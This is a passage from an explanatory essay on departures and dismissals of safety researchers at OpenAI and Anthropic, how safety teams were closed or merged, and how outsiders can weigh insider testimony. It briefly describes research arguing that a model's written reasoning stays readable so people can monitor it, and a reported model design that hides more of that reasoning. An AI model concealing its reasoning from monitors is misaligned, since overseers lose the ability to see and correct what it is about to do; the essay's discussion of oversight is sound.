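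Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures by people known for their concern about safety, including two researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over alleged leaks. Ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, contributed to a December 2023 post announcing Superalignment grants, and only three of them still worked at OpenAI the following May. That count is useful because it doesn't rely on anyone's account of their motives. But the departures followed the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. At least four of the eight, including Leike, appear not to have signed the staff letter demanding his return, so some of them may have left because their side had lost that dispute.

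In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very powerful AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, later the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, was leaving the company. He said he could have more impact outside, wanted to be less biased, and had done what he came to do. Obsolete reports that he also mentioned limits on what he could publish. He wrote that no leading developer was ready for AGI, but his reasons for leaving were milder than Leike's. OpenAI moved his colleagues to other teams and said it fully supported his decision.

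The Preparedness team, which had developed OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks, also became less distinct. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. By April 2025 his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, was working on healthcare applications as what he called an "intern". OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that one staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, oversaw decisions about safeguards. A former employee complained that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. In February 2026 the company closed its Mission Alignment team, the third such closure in 21 months.

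### Lost priority or integration

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern that its writer had also seen at Meta and Google. A company sets up a team of idealists, gradually cuts the team's funding as commercial pressure grows, then closes it and says the work is now everyone's responsibility. The companies reply that safety work does more good when it is spread throughout the organisation than when a separate group does it.

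Both views have some merit. The product managers who had never heard of their company's responsible AI team show how easily a company can ignore a separate group. But safety researchers who join product teams may report to managers whose bonuses depend on the launch date. Outsiders can't tell from a closure announcement which has happened, so they need to look at what follows.

| What to check | If the company integrated the work | If the work lost priority |
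|---|---|---|
| Staff a year later | Most still work on safety, in other teams | Most have left or work on products |
| Computing power | Safety research keeps its share after the closure | Its share was falling before the closure and stays low |
| Unfinished projects | Named people take them over | They stop without an announcement |
| Say over releases | Someone inherits it and sometimes causes a delay | Nobody inherits it, or nobody uses it |

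The loss of staff and the reported shortage of computing power suggest that Superalignment lost priority in 2024. However, OpenAI did not abandon the subject. By October 2026 it had published research on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, and it still employed researchers who argued for more. It had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, so somebody could still stop a release. The evidence on AGI Readiness is thinner. Its members moved to other teams, but their new job titles don't show whether they kept doing the same work.

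A company could answer most of these questions by publishing each year how many people and how much computing power it devotes to safety, using the same narrow definition each time. Under a broad definition, the total could rise while research on catastrophic risks shrank, because work that makes a chatbot follow instructions better can count as alignment and also help sell subscriptions.

### The dismissals of October 2026

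On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The paper argued that developers should keep this reasoning readable to people because it can reveal what the model is about to do. At OpenAI the researchers had raised concerns about new designs that would show less of this reasoning.

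The fullest account of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but hid more of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff suspected that the three researchers had passed design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

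Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says he heard that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies leaking anything, and says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

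Wang's account is different. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and had recently opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI says the three fired employees broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR they had broken the rules more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the firings. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR, which has since hired him, declined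 to comment on the firings.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or how, and nobody has publicly established who leaked the story about Astra. The descriptions of what managers said in the meetings come from the three themselves and have not been verified. Outsiders also don't know whether other employees used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs. Korbak says disappearing messages are an ordinary security precaution in Silicon Valley.

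That last question may be the most useful to pursue. Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher can break a rule and a company can be quicker to punish a critic for it. If OpenAI had found the same messages on ten employees' phones, the rule would look like a pretext if it fired only the three who campaigned for outside oversight, while its explanation would be much stronger if it fired all ten. Balesni himself has suggested an innocent explanation, saying part of him hoped the firings came from just a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

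OpenAI can also point out that it had tolerated public criticism from all three. Mowshowitz reproduces a post in which Korbak said he disliked much of what OpenAI did but was very happy that he was allowed to say so. Mowshowitz still thinks the company's record justifies suspicion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the researchers fired in 2024, says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders, and believes the real reason for his firing was that he took security concerns to the board. One disputed dismissal is weak evidence about another, but it is a fair reason to ask OpenAI for more than a general denial.

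The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, although the publicity may have helped. Their other fear, that staff would keep quiet about problems, is harder to test. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, and Wang worried that employees would not tell auditors "what's really going on". An evaluator with good access to records could still miss a problem if the only engineer who understood it said nothing.

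The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would protect both sides, because employees would know what they could say and the company could show which rule somebody had broken. The 20 House Democrats also asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to reply.

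### A resignation at Anthropic and a letter from staff

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". He wrote that they were racing to build AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He was therefore well placed to describe the pace of development, but less so to judge how the companies treated their safety teams.

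Coxon had joined Anthropic from OpenAI earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts genuine, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he argued that competition makes compromises on safety unavoidable, and that no company could build such systems responsibly without government action or an agreed slowdown. If he is right, a company can keep its beliefs and still act against them, and replacing its investors would not help much.

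Some of the people who stayed at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Both sides accepted the danger and disagreed about how to respond to it, so Coxon's resignation is poor evidence that Anthropic had stopped believing in its mission.

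Staff had already made a similar argument together in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, which said that industry, government and society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks. It warned that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Altman backed the idea of pacing in September. Leaders of both companies therefore supported a common slowdown, but this support did not commit either company to slow down by itself.

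Wang, who also signed, put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading developers. Many were still in their jobs, so the letter shows that current staff were concerned, as well as people who had quit. It is weaker evidence that they would defy an employer, because signing was fairly safe when their own chief executive or chief scientist had also signed. The other 90 per cent or so may have disagreed, preferred not to take part, or never seen the letter.

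### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave a company can criticise it more freely than those who stay, and they often have more to criticise. Suppose ten members of a 50-person safety team think their work has lost priority. Six of those ten leave, and four of the six speak publicly. A few contented members also leave but say nothing. A journalist would find four former members who gave the same account, although 80 per cent of the team disagreed with them.

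Suppose 40 of a company's 50 safety staff think their work has lost priority, but only four can risk saying so. A journalist would find the same four critics even if the other 36 had no complaint. The number of public critics is therefore weak evidence of how many employees share their view, unless one also knows what the rest would risk by speaking.

Former OpenAI employees say the company made departing staff promise never to criticise it or risk losing vested equity, shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could speak. OpenAI said later that year that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, but a threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

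In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, only seven of whom gave their names, published a letter calling for a right to warn the public. They wrote that confidentiality agreements blocked them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", as quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline can help if a middle manager is hiding a problem from the directors, but it is much less useful if the directors already know about it.

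Critics can have interests too. Leike joined Anthropic soon after he left OpenAI, and it is easy to think badly of a new employer's rival. The experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that taking a side can bias people who are trying to be fair. Dismissed employees want to defend their reputations. Employees who stay and praise their leaders may own shares that will be worth more if the public trusts the company.

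Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest, as with Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his equity or Hubinger's admission about his own employer. Kokotajlo's sacrifice shows that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about what a company will do. Testimony is also more convincing when it is specific. OpenAI could have refuted Leike's complaint about computing power with monthly figures, whereas his remark that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" is largely a judgement.

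Outsiders could learn more if an independent body surveyed all of a company's safety staff each year, anonymously, about whether they had enough computing power and whether a manager had overruled them to meet a launch date. It could ask the same questions of people who had left since the last survey. If current and former staff gave similar answers, it would be harder to dismiss critics as a disgruntled minority. The company would have to agree not to see individual replies, because on a team of eight people it might quickly guess who wrote what.
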